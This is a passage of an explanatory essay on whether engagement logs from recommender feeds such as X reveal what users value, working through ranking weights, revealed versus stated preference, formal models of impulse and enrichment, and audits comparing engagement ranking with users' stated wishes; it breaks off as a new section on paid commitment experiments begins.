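# Inferring what users value from behaviour shaped by engagement-optimised feeds

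## What a feed records and what it is taken to show

A recommender system is software that picks and orders a few items for a person from a collection too large to look through. YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and X each use one to fill the feed, the stream of posts or clips that appears when someone opens the app. Most large feeds are engagement-optimised, meaning that they rank items with a model trained to predict and increase engagement. Engagement is measured use of the platform, such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and session length.

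A feed records what its users do, and for many people that record is far longer than anything they have told a company about their tastes. Designers of recommender systems treat it as evidence of what people want, and designers of AI assistants that choose someone's reading or sort their messages have reason to do the same. But engagement-optimised feeds are built to produce more of the behaviour they record, so it is unclear how much that behaviour shows about what people value.

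Ruth, a hypothetical user, watches about forty short clips most nights. When a friend or a survey asks what she would like to see in her feed, she says long news articles. She once set a thirty-minute daily limit on the app, but when the notice appears she overrides it and keeps watching.

### From candidate posts to a logged response

The procedure is easiest to follow at X, formerly Twitter, because the company has published much of its code. X (2026) explains in the notes to that code that the system collects candidate posts from two sources each time a user opens the feed. One is a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows. The other is a search across everyone else's posts, in which a model turns the user's engagement history into a list of numbers, turns each post into a similar list, and fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates,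 old posts, posts by blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial walkthrough of the August 2026 version, puts the resulting pool at a few thousand posts.

For each candidate, a heavier model then makes about sixty predictions, including how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, follow or mute its author, or report it. X says it has removed all hand-written features from this step. The model works from the user's sequence of past engagements. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, the version X released in January 2026 used the last 128 posts the user had engaged with.

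To get from sixty predictions to one ranking, the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

*score*(*u*, *i*) = Σₐ *w*ₐ × *P*(*a* | *u*, *i*)

Here *u* is the user, *i* is the item and *a* runs over the possible actions. The model learns the probabilities *P* from data, and people at the company choose the weights *w*.

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report in the Russian trade press, lists the weights that X published on 13 August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. Each weight multiplies the probability that one viewer will take that action, not a count of what other people have done. X added a note the next day to correct readers who had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Since a report is on average more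 than a thousand times less likely than a like, it needs a large weight to affect the score at all. The weights therefore reflect both how rare an action is and how much the company thinks it matters, so they don't measure how strongly each action expresses a want. They also change between releases. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick that follows the releases, lists "not interested" at −47.52 by late September.

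Suppose Ruth's feed uses the August weights and has to rank two posts, one with a short clip and one with a link to a long news article. The table shows six of the model's sixty or so predictions, with invented values. For viewing time, the model predicts seconds instead of a probability, and the unofficial walk-through gives the weight as 0.004 per second.

| Action | Weight | Clip: prediction | Clip: product | Article: prediction | Article: product |
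|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.008 | 0.040 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.120 |
| Seconds of viewing | 0.004 | 40 | 0.160 | 10 | 0.040 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.001 | −0.043 | 0.002 | −0.086 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00005 | −0.012 | 0.00005 | −0.012 |
| **Score** | | | **0.245** | | **0.132** |

The clip goes first. Now set the weight on viewing time to zero. The article leads, 0.092 to 0.085, though nothing about Ruth or about the predictions has changed. (In the real system, normalisation inside the model also affects how much each term contributes, so this is arithmetic on the published coefficients and no more.)

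People have disagreed for some time about whether lingering on a post should count. When Twitter first published its formula in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed the apparent absence of such passive signals in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute). He argued that ranking on them promotes trashy material that people cannot help staring at but would never share. However, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) lists lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes among the ten kinds of engagement that Twitter's ranking predicted that April. It also cites a report that TikTok's algorithm predicted how long a user would watch each video. For someone like Ruth, who watches a lot and rarely presses anything, viewing time is most of the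 available evidence.

X adjusts the weighted sum before settling the final order. It cuts the score of a second post by the same author to 62.5 per cent, multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, and spreads similar posts apart. It selects fifty posts but displays thirty-five, because checks after the ranking remove some for spam, violence and the like.

Then the user acts on the item or scrolls past it, and the platform logs the response together with the item. Engineers use the log to train the next version of the model. Narayanan pointed out that nobody could tell from Twitter's code alone why a given tweet reached a given person, because the ranking depended on models that had learned from past engagement, and Twitter could not release those models without exposing its users' data. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions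 on Digital Platforms*, describes a loop in which behaviour becomes data, data train the algorithm, the algorithm determines what people see, and what they see affects their behaviour. Ruth's fortieth clip tonight is a training example for the model that will later choose her clips. The same log records her decision to override the time limit as additional minutes of viewing.

### Reading the log as preference

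The procedure so far can predict Ruth's behaviour without assuming anything about what she wants. Inferring her preferences from that behaviour is a further step, one with a long history in economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of consumer demand on observed purchases, without any claim about the buyer's satisfaction. If a shopper buys basket A when basket B would have cost no more, she has revealed a preference for A over B. If her preferences are consistent, she should not buy B on another day when she can afford A. An economist who knows the prices, her budget and her purchases can check this and, with enough purchases, rank the baskets.

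Milli and colleagues write that engagement-based ranking algorithms treat a user's engagement with an item as an indication that she wants to see it. Lerman describes the broader assumption that behaviour is a useful proxy for what users want, need or value, and calls it effective for personalisation but imperfect.

The assumption that choices reveal preferences is a bigger one in a feed than in a shop. Samuelson's shopper chooses from a known set of affordable baskets. Ruth chooses between the clip that is playing, a next clip she has not seen, and putting the phone down, and the long article may not be among her options. A shopper also knows when she is making a purchase, whereas a user may not notice that she has paused for nine seconds over a video of a collapsing crane.

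Platforms still have good practical reasons to rely on the log. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the…* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) divides a recommender's work into representing items, modelling the user and matching the two. Behavioural data serve all three tasks. The system learns what a clip is like from how large numbers of people respond to it, learns what Ruth is like by comparing her with other users, and combines the two. Without continuous logging, the systems degrade sharply. Platforms also have a commercial reason. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute observes that companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because those figures measure the attention they sell to advertisers. Such a company would want the log even if it were poor evidence of anyone's preferences.

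A personal AI assistant need not depend on advertising, and it can ask users what they value. Lazar and colleagues build on this by proposing that a language model that understands both the content and the user's own account of her goals could rank items without a history of her clicks. Users or regulators could then forbid the collection of such data without reducing quality. They concede that commercial incentives may lead companies to add language models to existing systems that rely on behavioural data instead, and they list robust preference modelling among the unsolved problems. Assistants are also likely to use behavioural records because questions take up the user's time, her answers are few and often vague, and the record already exists. If an assistant takes Ruth's request for long articles at face value and then finds that she opens none of them, it has to decide how to interpret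 that.

### What Ruth prefers

Several different things go by the name of preference, and Ruth's case pulls them apart.

A *revealed preference* is one that an observer attributes to a person because she chose one available option over another. Lazar and colleagues limit the options to those she notices. By this standard, Ruth prefers short clips, and after thirty minutes of them she prefers watching another minute to stopping.

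A *stated preference* is what a person says she wants when someone asks. Milli and colleagues asked people, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter, and found that the answers and the ranking can differ. Ruth's stated preference is for long news articles. A stated preference depends on the question. If the form had asked what she would like to watch when she is tired, she might have said clips.

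*Considered preference* is what a person would choose with adequate information, a fair range of options and enough self-control. No one has offered Ruth those conditions, so we have to partly guess what she would choose. Her time limit is a clue, since she set it when no clip was playing. Suppose she would watch a mix of clips and good ten-minute news reports for half an hour and then stop, if her feed offered both and the limit held. That differs from both what she does and what she says, but an experimenter could partly test it by adding the reports to her feed and enforcing the limit.

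*Informed preference* is what a person would want, or would want her actual self to want, if she were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. The definition includes the second alternative because a fully informed Ruth might have different tastes from the actual Ruth, and would then do better to choose on her behalf, as an adviser does. Suppose the informed Ruth would see that she loses an hour's sleep by watching news at bedtime and learns little that she wouldn't hear on the morning radio, and that the only clips she is later glad of are the jokes she sends to her brother. She would then want her actual self to watch five or six of those and put the phone away. No experiment can supply full information, so informed preference is harder to establish than considered preference, and philosophers disagree about whether it is always well defined.

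The other distinction concerns what a ranking of options is for. A *descriptive preference* is the ranking that best explains and predicts what a person does. If the model expects Ruth to watch forty clips and she does, it has succeeded as a description. The forecast can be sound even if the ranking depends heavily on tiredness, habit and autoplay, because these affect what she will do tonight.

A *normative preference* is the ranking that ought to count when we ask what serves the person. Accurate prediction does not settle which ranking that is, so someone has to argue for one candidate over another. The argument for Ruth's revealed preference is stronger than it may look. Serious adults are expected to want long news articles, and it is easy to say one wants them, so what she does night after night, with other apps and a bookshelf within reach, may be better evidence of what she wants.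 But Ruth also chose to set the time limit, and she set it as freely as she later overrode it. If actions reveal preferences, these two reveal opposite ones, and some further reason is needed to decide which should count. An engagement log does not provide that reason, since it records the extra minutes and may not record the limit at all.

A system that serves Ruth could aim to give her forty clips, long articles, a mixed half-hour, or five jokes and an early night. One question is whether it should follow her behaviour or aim at what she would want on reflection or with full information. Another is how well it can infer either target from a record that an engagement-optimised feed helped to produce. These questions are partly independent, because the target worth serving may not be the easiest to infer, and may leave too little trace in the data for any system to find.

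## Users who do more of what they want less

Suppose the company behind Ruth's feed had no advertisers and wanted only to improve her evenings. It would still have to work out whether the nights when she watches forty clips are her best nights or her worst. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of a platform in this position. The platform cares about its users' welfare, observes only how long they stay, and takes longer sessions to be better ones. (Kleinberg and colleagues published the final version in *Management Science* in 2024.)

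They compare the platform to a party host who finds an empty bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved the chips and want more, or he may hope the host will put the bowl out of reach. Refilling every empty bowl does no harm with salad, but it may make things worse with chips, even if the host means well. A browser add-on that re-ranked the feed on the user's behalf would have the same difficulty if her behaviour were its only evidence.

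### Two decision processes in one session

The model divides a user into two decision processes, one impulsive and one forward-looking. Kleinberg and colleagues call them "system 1" and "system 2", labels borrowed from the psychology of fast and slow thinking, but most of their ideas come from the economics of self-control, which studies conflicts between a person's short-run and long-run selves.

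The user meets items one at a time, and the impulsive process responds first. If an item appeals to it, she goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the forward-looking process decides whether she stays. The forward-looking process also decides whether she opens the app at all, taking into account the extra items that impulse will lead her to watch.

Four quantities describe the situation:

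- *Value*, v, is the average worth of an item to the forward-looking process while it is still interested.
- The *outside option*, W, is what she could have got from the same time elsewhere.
- *Span*, q, is the probability, after each item, that the forward-looking process still wants more. Once its interest ends, further items in that session are worth nothing to it.
- *Moreishness*, p, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive process and so carries her on to the next one.

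A session then has a wanted part and an overrun. The wanted part ends after each item with probability 1 − q, so it lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each gives her a net benefit of v − W. After that she would like to leave, but she can't do so until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive process. If the last wanted item has no such appeal, there is no overrun. On average the overrun lasts p/(1 − p) items, and each costs her W, the value of the time. Adding the two parts gives

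*expected utility* = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

*expected session length* = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

"Utility" here means net benefit according to the forward-looking process. If the first expression is negative, she stays away and both quantities are zero.

Suppose W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8, and the platform makes its content more moreish while everything else stays fixed.

| Moreishness p | Expected session length | Expected utility |
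|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Each additional item lengthens the session by one and lowers the user's utility by one. At p = 10/11, the loss from the overrun equals the benefit of the part she wanted, and above that she is better off never opening the app. The platform would see her sessions triple in length and then stop altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this to people who quit "cold turkey", and remark that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

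If moreishness stays at zero and the span rises from 0.8 to 13/14, the average session is again 14 items long, but her utility is 28 because she wanted to watch every item. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, sessions had the same average length, but her utility was 1.

A platform that recorded the length of every session, not just the average, could tell these two cases apart. One session in fourteen ends after a single item in the high-span case, compared with one in fifty in the moreish case. But swapping p and q leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged, so no record of lengths could separate some pairs of feeds. This is a small case of the general problem that behaviour alone underdetermines preference. A feed with span 0.9 and moreishness 0.8 produces the same distribution as one with span 0.8 and moreishness 0.9, but Ruth's utility is 16 from the first and 1 from the second.

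Different choice data and further assumptions can sometimes reveal more about what users value. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) treats each choice as a mixture of an impulsive decision and a deliberate one. If behaviour obeys five postulates, exactly one such mixture describes it. That would still not settle which of the two processes a platform ought to serve.

Another option is to ask people. Kleinberg and colleagues suppose that a short survey after some sessions gives a rough measure of utility, and work out how it should vary with session length. Once sessions are long enough, utility rises with length if span exceeds moreishness and falls if moreishness exceeds span. For the more moreish of the two feeds just described, expected utility peaks at about 3.7 in sessions of nine items, turns negative at twenty-two, and reaches −14 at forty. For the other feed, it keeps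 rising, reaching about 57 at forty. A modest number of answers might therefore show what millions of session lengths could not, provided that people answer from the forward-looking point of view. The number of people who still open the app also provides some information.

The model assumes that items are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that watching them changes neither the user's tastes nor what the platform shows her next. Kleinberg and colleagues also analysed a version in which interest fades by a constant proportion with each item. Users behave much the same in that version, except that as moreishness increases, session length rises in stretches separated by sudden drops.

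The cold-turkey result depends most on the assumption that the user correctly forecasts what a visit will be worth to her. Quitting therefore protects only users who realise beforehand that they will watch too much. If Ruth thinks each night that she'll watch five clips, she will keep opening an app with p = 0.95, even though the formula gives her −9 a session.

### When longer sessions serve the user

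A platform controls p, q and v only indirectly, by changing features of what it shows, such as the length of clips or the share of posts from strangers. Each change can move all three quantities in ways the platform doesn't observe. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations the platform can reach the *content manifold*. In each of their three examples, the platform can move in a single direction.

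When the platform improves quality, span (q) and value (v) both rise and moreishness stays at zero. If q goes from 0.8 to 0.9 and v from 3 to 3.1, the session grows from 5 items to 10 and utility rises from 10 to 21. In this case, a platform that maximised session length would also maximise welfare.

The table above shows what happens when the platform raises moreishness alone. The longest session then always leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero, because the platform lengthens sessions by adding overrun until she is indifferent between coming and staying away.

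Their last example ties value to moreishness, with v = v₀ + kp for some positive k. A funny clip, for example, may be both harder to leave and better to have watched. With q = 0.8 and W = 1 as before, v₀ = 3 and k = 1, utility rises from 10 at p = 0 to about 11.5 at p ≈ 0.55, where sessions average 6.2 items. It then falls to zero at p ≈ 0.94, where sessions average 19.7 items. This user is therefore better off on a platform with some moreishness than on one with none. This holds only if value rises fast enough with p. The proof requires k to exceed W(1 − q), which is 0.2 here. Below that, even a little moreishness lowers her utility.

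In all three examples, the platform's first experiment looks like a success because sessions get longer. The platform cannot tell from session length which example it is in.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove two theorems about content manifolds in general (3.1 and 3.2 in the conference version, 4.1 and 4.2 in the revised text). They show in Theorem 3.1 that if the engagement-maximising feed gives the user strictly less utility than the utility-maximising feed, it either is more moreish or has higher span and lower value. The proof starts by assuming that the engagement-maximising feed is no more moreish. Its longer sessions must then come from higher span, and its value must be lower, because otherwise it would give the user at least as much utility as the other feed.

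Higher span and lower value can occur together without any lapse of self-control. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, someone wants to pair her earphones with her phone. Suppose one good video, with value 6 and span 0, solves the problem. She watches only that video, for a net gain of 5. A series of poor videos, each with value 2 and span 0.75, keeps her watching for four items, for a net gain of 4. She wanted to watch every video, but a platform that maximises session length still picks the worse feed.

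Theorem 3.2 gives conditions under which maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising utility. Suppose that no feed the platform could serve has moreishness above α, and that the average value of every such feed lies within β of some common level v₀. Then the engagement-maximising feed costs the user at most

2β × (*expected session length at the best feed*) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α).

Suppose v₀ = 3, α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, and the best feed gives her five items and a utility of 10. The loss is then at most about 1.2. If α is 0.9 instead, the bound is about 29, which guarantees nothing.

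The condition on β is demanding because it rules out feeds that differ much in average value, and improving average value is a large part of what people hope a recommender will do. The theorem covers platforms whose main remaining task is to find content that holds a user's interest for longer, at roughly constant quality and without much pull. Whether any large feed fits that description is an empirical question.

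The same framework covers break reminders. A feed mixed from several sources behaves like a single feed whose p, q and v are the weighted averages. A reminder acts as an item with no appeal to impulse, no value, and no effect on the user's remaining appetite. If reminders replace one item in ten in the feed with p = 0.9, the average session falls from 14 items to 9.8, counting the reminders, and utility rises from 1 to 5.2. In the feed with p = 0, the same change lowers utility slightly, from 10 to 9.4. So a sharp drop in viewing after a platform introduces reminders is evidence that its content was moreish.

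### Does the forward-looking process hold the real preference?

Ruth has a reminder of this kind, and she overrides it. In the model, a reminder puts the forward-looking process in control, so her override counts as a decision that the next clip is worth her time. We can count it as an impulse only if the pull of the last clip survives the reminder, which would mean the reminder doesn't work as the model assumes. The two readings imply opposite things about what would serve her, and it's hard to see how we could tell from her viewing record which is right.

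Kleinberg and colleagues assume the authority of the forward-looking process rather than deriving it. They acknowledge that one could describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but choose to treat the long-run set as her "actual" preferences and impulse as an obstacle to them.

There is a reasonable case for that choice. The forward-looking process compares whole sessions with other ways of spending the evening. The impulsive process reacts only to the item on the screen, whether Ruth has watched five clips or fifty, and whether or not she has to be up at six. We therefore can't use it to judge which of two evenings was better for her. People also act on their long-run preferences even when that means giving something up, for instance when they delete an app they use every day.

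In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) also consider a platform that lets each user choose, at the start, between an engagement-based recommender and one that serves her long-run goals. They predict that users with two selves would always choose the second, because it serves the self making the choice. This explanation weakens their argument, because it makes the result depend on when the platform asks. Ruth might choose differently if asked halfway through a very good clip, and the argument gives no independent reason to prefer her earlier answer.

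The main objection is that the model counts every item in the overrun as a pure loss of W, although impulsive enjoyment is still enjoyment. Ruth may laugh at clips six to fourteen, and half an hour of laughter is good even if she had planned to read. Let h be the worth of that enjoyment per overrun item. The session with p = 0.9 then has a total worth of 1 + 9h instead of 1. If h is greater than W, the overrun makes her better off, and her forward-looking process wrongly counts it as a loss. People can be too strict with themselves, and someone who thinks serious adults read long articles may set a limit out of guilt.

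Enjoyment that Ruth endorses can enter the model through v, as in the example where moreishness and value rise together, and Kleinberg and colleagues reject the view that every appeal to impulse reduces welfare. But this covers only the part of the session she wanted, because the value of overrun items is zero by definition, even if they make her laugh.

A better reply is that an item's pull is different from the pleasure it gives. The model uses the impulsive process only to determine whether an item led her on to the next. If she watched a ninth clip, the eighth had some pull, but she may not have enjoyed it, since people do keep scrolling through material they find dull. Anyone who claims that she enjoyed the overrun needs evidence beyond the extra minutes in the log.

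Much of the formal argument still holds if we give impulsive pleasure some weight. As long as h is below W, each overrun item still leaves the user worse off, by W − h instead of W, and the proof of Theorem 3.1 still works. If h is above W, the proof fails, and more moreishness, with span and value fixed, is better for her. The ambiguity of session length is harder to remove. The two fourteen-item sessions were worth 1 + 9h and 28, which are equal only when h = 3, the value of a wanted item. Unless unwanted viewing is as good for Ruth as wanted viewing, a platform trying to serve her needs to know more than her session length.

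The claim that impulse can make longer sessions worse for her assumes that impulsive enjoyment should count for less. That assumption is plausible for someone who sets limits and regrets breaking them, but much less so for someone who never wished to stop. The claim that session length is ambiguous mostly doesn't depend on it.

### Enrichment and temptation

In the basic model a user decides only whether to continue. On YouTube or Netflix she also picks what to watch, and Anwar and colleagues model that choice. Each item has some *enrichment*, the inherent value she gets from consuming it, and some *temptation*, its immediate appeal. Both vary from person to person. She chooses the option with the highest score, where

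*choice score* = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to enrichment when she chooses. Her options are the recommended items and one outside option, which changes from occasion to occasion.

Suppose Ruth's λ is 0.25 and her app offers a menu. The values below are invented.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long article | 9 | 1 | 3.0 |
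| Ten-minute news report | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Short clip | 2 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Outside: another app | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Outside: sleep | 8 | 3 | 4.25 |

If the user's alternative is another app, recommending the article is a mistake, because she will ignore it and open the other app, which is worth 1 to her. The clip would be worth 2 and the news report 6. If her alternative is sleep, the article is the best recommendation, because she will ignore it and go to bed, which is worth 8. The news report would keep her up and be worth only 6. One of the researchers learned about outside options after keeping a Netflix DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* for four months, returning it unwatched, and finally seeing the film on a fifteen-hour flight.

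An extra recommendation can also do harm, although in the usual theory it is harmless because a user can ignore it. If the app shows the clip beside the news report, Ruth takes the clip, and her enrichment falls from 6 to 2. Kleinberg and colleagues find a similar effect when users pick from several thumbnails. If each of ten thumbnails has a 10 per cent chance of triggering impulse, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. A longer menu also gives the forward-looking process better options, so maximising engagement tends to make the menu too long, though they construct a case where the menu is too short.

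Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is always to recommend the available item with the highest expected enrichment, counting what she gets from the outside option if she declines. If the other app and sleep are equally likely, the article yields 4.5 on average, the clip 2 and the news report 6, so the system should recommend the report. It doesn't need to plan ahead, even though she never consumes the same item twice. But the proof assumes that the platform knows everything about her except which outside option she has that day.

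The method estimates enrichment by combining choices with ratings. It assumes that ratings also mix enrichment and temptation but put more weight on enrichment, because people reflect more when they rate than when they choose. If Ruth's ratings put a weight of 0.75 on enrichment, the clip has a feedback score of 3.5, compared with its choice score of 6.5. If both weights are known, the two scores give two equations, whose solution is an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8. If the weights were equal, the two equations would be the same and the method could not recover either value. In practice, the platform must also estimate the weights, assume a form for the distribution of outside options' choice scores, and ask users how enriching their time off the platform is.

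In simulations with 1,000 artificial users and 250 items, their recommender produced more enrichment than four others, which ranked items by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks. When the platform's items were more enriching and less tempting than the options outside it, ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings because it kept users away from those worse options. They then tested their method on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. MovieLens doesn't record which films users had to choose from, so they simulated the choices, and they assumed that its ratings reflect enrichment alone. Their method again did best, but the simulated choices followed their own model of how people choose, and the tests included no real users choosing from its recommendations.

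Anwar and colleagues say that their model is better suited to services where people choose what to watch than to feeds such as Instagram's, where users consume almost every recommended item. Ruth's clips are closer to an Instagram feed. Anwar and colleagues also decline to define enrichment, which may stand for stated preferences, long-term benefit or some other intrinsic value. This avoids the dispute over which self holds the actual preference until someone has to write the rating question. Ruth might answer "Did you enjoy this?" and "Was this worth your time?" differently for the same clip, and the system would learn a different enrichment from each question.

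## Evidence on the gap between engagement and what users say they want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about tweets from their own feeds. Their audit, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, compares Twitter's default engagement-based ranking with the reverse-chronological timeline users could switch to, which showed the newest tweets from the accounts they followed.

The participants were adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. Each installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked timeline while a screen hid the page, so that nobody read them early. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. On average, two or three tweets appeared in both sets. Participants then rated all the tweets in one shuffled list. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or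 happy each author was, how the tweet made them feel, and whether it was political. They also said whether they wanted more tweets like it, answering "no", "indifferent" or "yes". In all, 806 people completed 1,730 surveys.

A user's feed might be angry because she follows angry accounts, or because she wants the angriest tweets from those accounts. Comparing the timelines removes the effect of whom she follows, since she would see angry tweets in either order. The question about each tweet tests whether she wants the angriest ones, which Twitter had no setting to request.

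The table shows the difference engagement ranking made, in standard deviations. The standard deviation here measures how widely participants' average answers varied in the chronological timeline.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | no clear difference |
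| Reader wants tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking chose. If "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, the difference is 0.023 points, equivalent to one answer in 43 moving up a step. The average score was about 0.5 in both timelines, so at least half of the tweets in each got a "yes", and most of these people were not seeing feeds full of tweets they rejected.

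Political tweets went the other way, by the equivalent of one answer in fifteen moving down a step. The ranking also raised the share of tweets in which one political side expressed hostility to the other, from 8.5 to 11.6 per cent, and readers came away thinking somewhat worse of their political opponents. (Whether such effects last is a separate question, which other experiments address.)

Milli and colleagues note that randomised tests inside Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. They conclude that the ranking serves users' revealed preferences and fails to serve their stated ones, particularly in politics. The political results support this well, but "fails to serve" is a bit strong for the feed as a whole, since stated preference also leaned towards the ranking. A fairer summary is that the ranking put much more anger in the feed and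 people wanted the feed about as much as before.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users in general. The comparison also covers only one moment. Over the years, a ranked feed affects which accounts people follow and what those accounts post, so it had already partly shaped the chronological timeline. X has since replaced the ranking model that the study tested.

### A feed built from the answers

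Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third timeline. For each person, they kept the ten tweets that person had rated highest out of about twenty, breaking ties at random. These tweets expressed less anger, partisanship and hostility than those in the engagement timeline, and they left readers happier.

Most of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. Readers saw fewer tweets hostile to their own side, but about as many hostile to the other side. The new timeline also did no better than the engagement timeline at improving what readers thought of their opponents.

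The pool of tweets was small, and engagement ranking had picked about half of it. People might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. Ties were also broken at random, and since at least half the tweets got a "yes" on average, a typical reader had about ten or more tweets tied for ten places. When Milli and colleagues instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, hostile content fell a great deal and readers' exposure to their own side did not rise. Much of the side effect therefore came from using a three-point scale, which could not measure how much people wanted each tweet.

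The Twitter audit's result still complicates a popular explanation of the gap. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automating Automaticity* that people rely more on bias when they act quickly and without thinking, so an algorithm trained on quick actions such as lingering will reproduce that bias. As Milli and colleagues summarise the paper's evidence, ranking by engagement on Facebook increased people's exposure to others of their own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. In the Twitter audit, ranking by stated preference increased people's exposure to their own political side.

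Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own side in politics is partly deliberate. Many people would be embarrassed to find that they scroll past faces of another race, and would correct for it if asked, but far fewer are embarrassed to prefer their own party. Asking people what they want can therefore remove a bias they reject, but it also lets a bias they endorse shape the feed more directly.

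### Replying to what one dislikes

A model trained on engagement may choose political tweets that people say they don't want partly because people engage with what angers them. Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz tested this in field studies published in 2024 as *The confrontation effect*. According to *Rage clicks*, a Tulane University press release, they showed political posts on Facebook to more than 500,000 Americans and found that people were far more likely to comment on or react to posts that contradicted their beliefs. The posts were paid placements, so people saw them without having followed anyone. For example, conservatives engaged more with posts supporting gun control than with posts opposing it, according to *Outrage Drives Online Users to Engage with Ideology Inconsistent Political Content*, an abstract of a talk on the same studies. The researchers attribute the difference to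 outrage.

A ranking formula can give a post more exposure because people are likely to argue with it. Suppose Ruth's brother opposes gun control, and X's model predicts a 2% chance that he will reply to a post supporting it and a 10% chance that he will like a post opposing it. Under the August 2026 weights, the predicted reply adds 0.1 to the first post's score, and the predicted like adds 0.05 to the second's. Angry and friendly replies count the same. A 0.2% chance that he presses "not interested" on the first post would subtract 0.086 from its score, so which post ranks higher depends heavily on whether angry people use that button or just argue.

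The studies are large, and they show clearly that people don't always approve of the posts they comment on. They are weaker evidence that people would rather not have seen those posts. Tulane University's press release says the many critics who comment on Kamala Harris's account would likely prefer not to follow it, but that is a guess, and some people enjoy arguing. The audit fills part of this gap because researchers asked users what they wanted. The press release also limits the claim to politics and says that engagement with sport or fashion reflects interest. This fits the audit, where users' stated preferences went against the ranking only for political tweets.

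### Ten coins for an ideal feed

In a smaller study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) measured engagement and stated preference in the same people, Americans aged 18 to 24 who got news from social media. Each participant had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Half the posts came from sources the researchers classed as low quality: an outlet with a poor reliability rating, a conspiracy page, and one strongly partisan page from each side. Participants then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed.

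Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality posts but didn't engage with them more. One participant recalled liking a conspiracy post once and then getting a lot of similar material.

Kim and colleagues took the gap's existence as settled by earlier work and wanted to learn how people explain it, so they chose 20 people who showed one for the full study. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how common the gap is. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 showed a gap, but the test may have been very easy to meet. A participant counted as having a gap if she engaged with low-quality news after giving that category one coin or less. Participants had ten coins to divide among eight posts, so someone who liked all eight equally would give most of them a single coin. If the threshold applied to each kind of post separately, one reaction to a low-quality post could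 then count as a gap.

In the second part, each participant picked one of three fictional people (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative), then chose and ordered posts for that person's feed from a set of fifteen. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a feed that sorted the same posts by how much engagement they had received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement-sorted feed less than random orderings did, and they put more trustworthy sources near the top.

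This comparison addresses the original question only indirectly, because one feed reflects what a crowd of Facebook users reacted to and the other reflects what a participant thought would suit an invented stranger. Neither shows what the participant herself clicks or wants. Four of the twenty participants also built feeds much like the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a company would. The other two wanted educational and trustworthy posts but didn't know which outlets were reliable.

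The study's participants built feeds that mixed political perspectives about as much as the engagement feed did, whereas the stated-preference timeline in the Twitter audit cut opponents out. The researchers had deliberately balanced the set of posts, and many participants were independents, which may explain some of the difference. The tasks also differed. People building a whole feed can put Fox News next to CNN because they want both, as one participant did, but people rating tweets one at a time can only say whether they want more like each one. They may say no to every opposing tweet even if they'd like a few in their feed.

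### Paying to use an app less

A sceptic can dismiss all these answers as cheap talk. Two economic experiments meet this objection by studying choices that have consequences.

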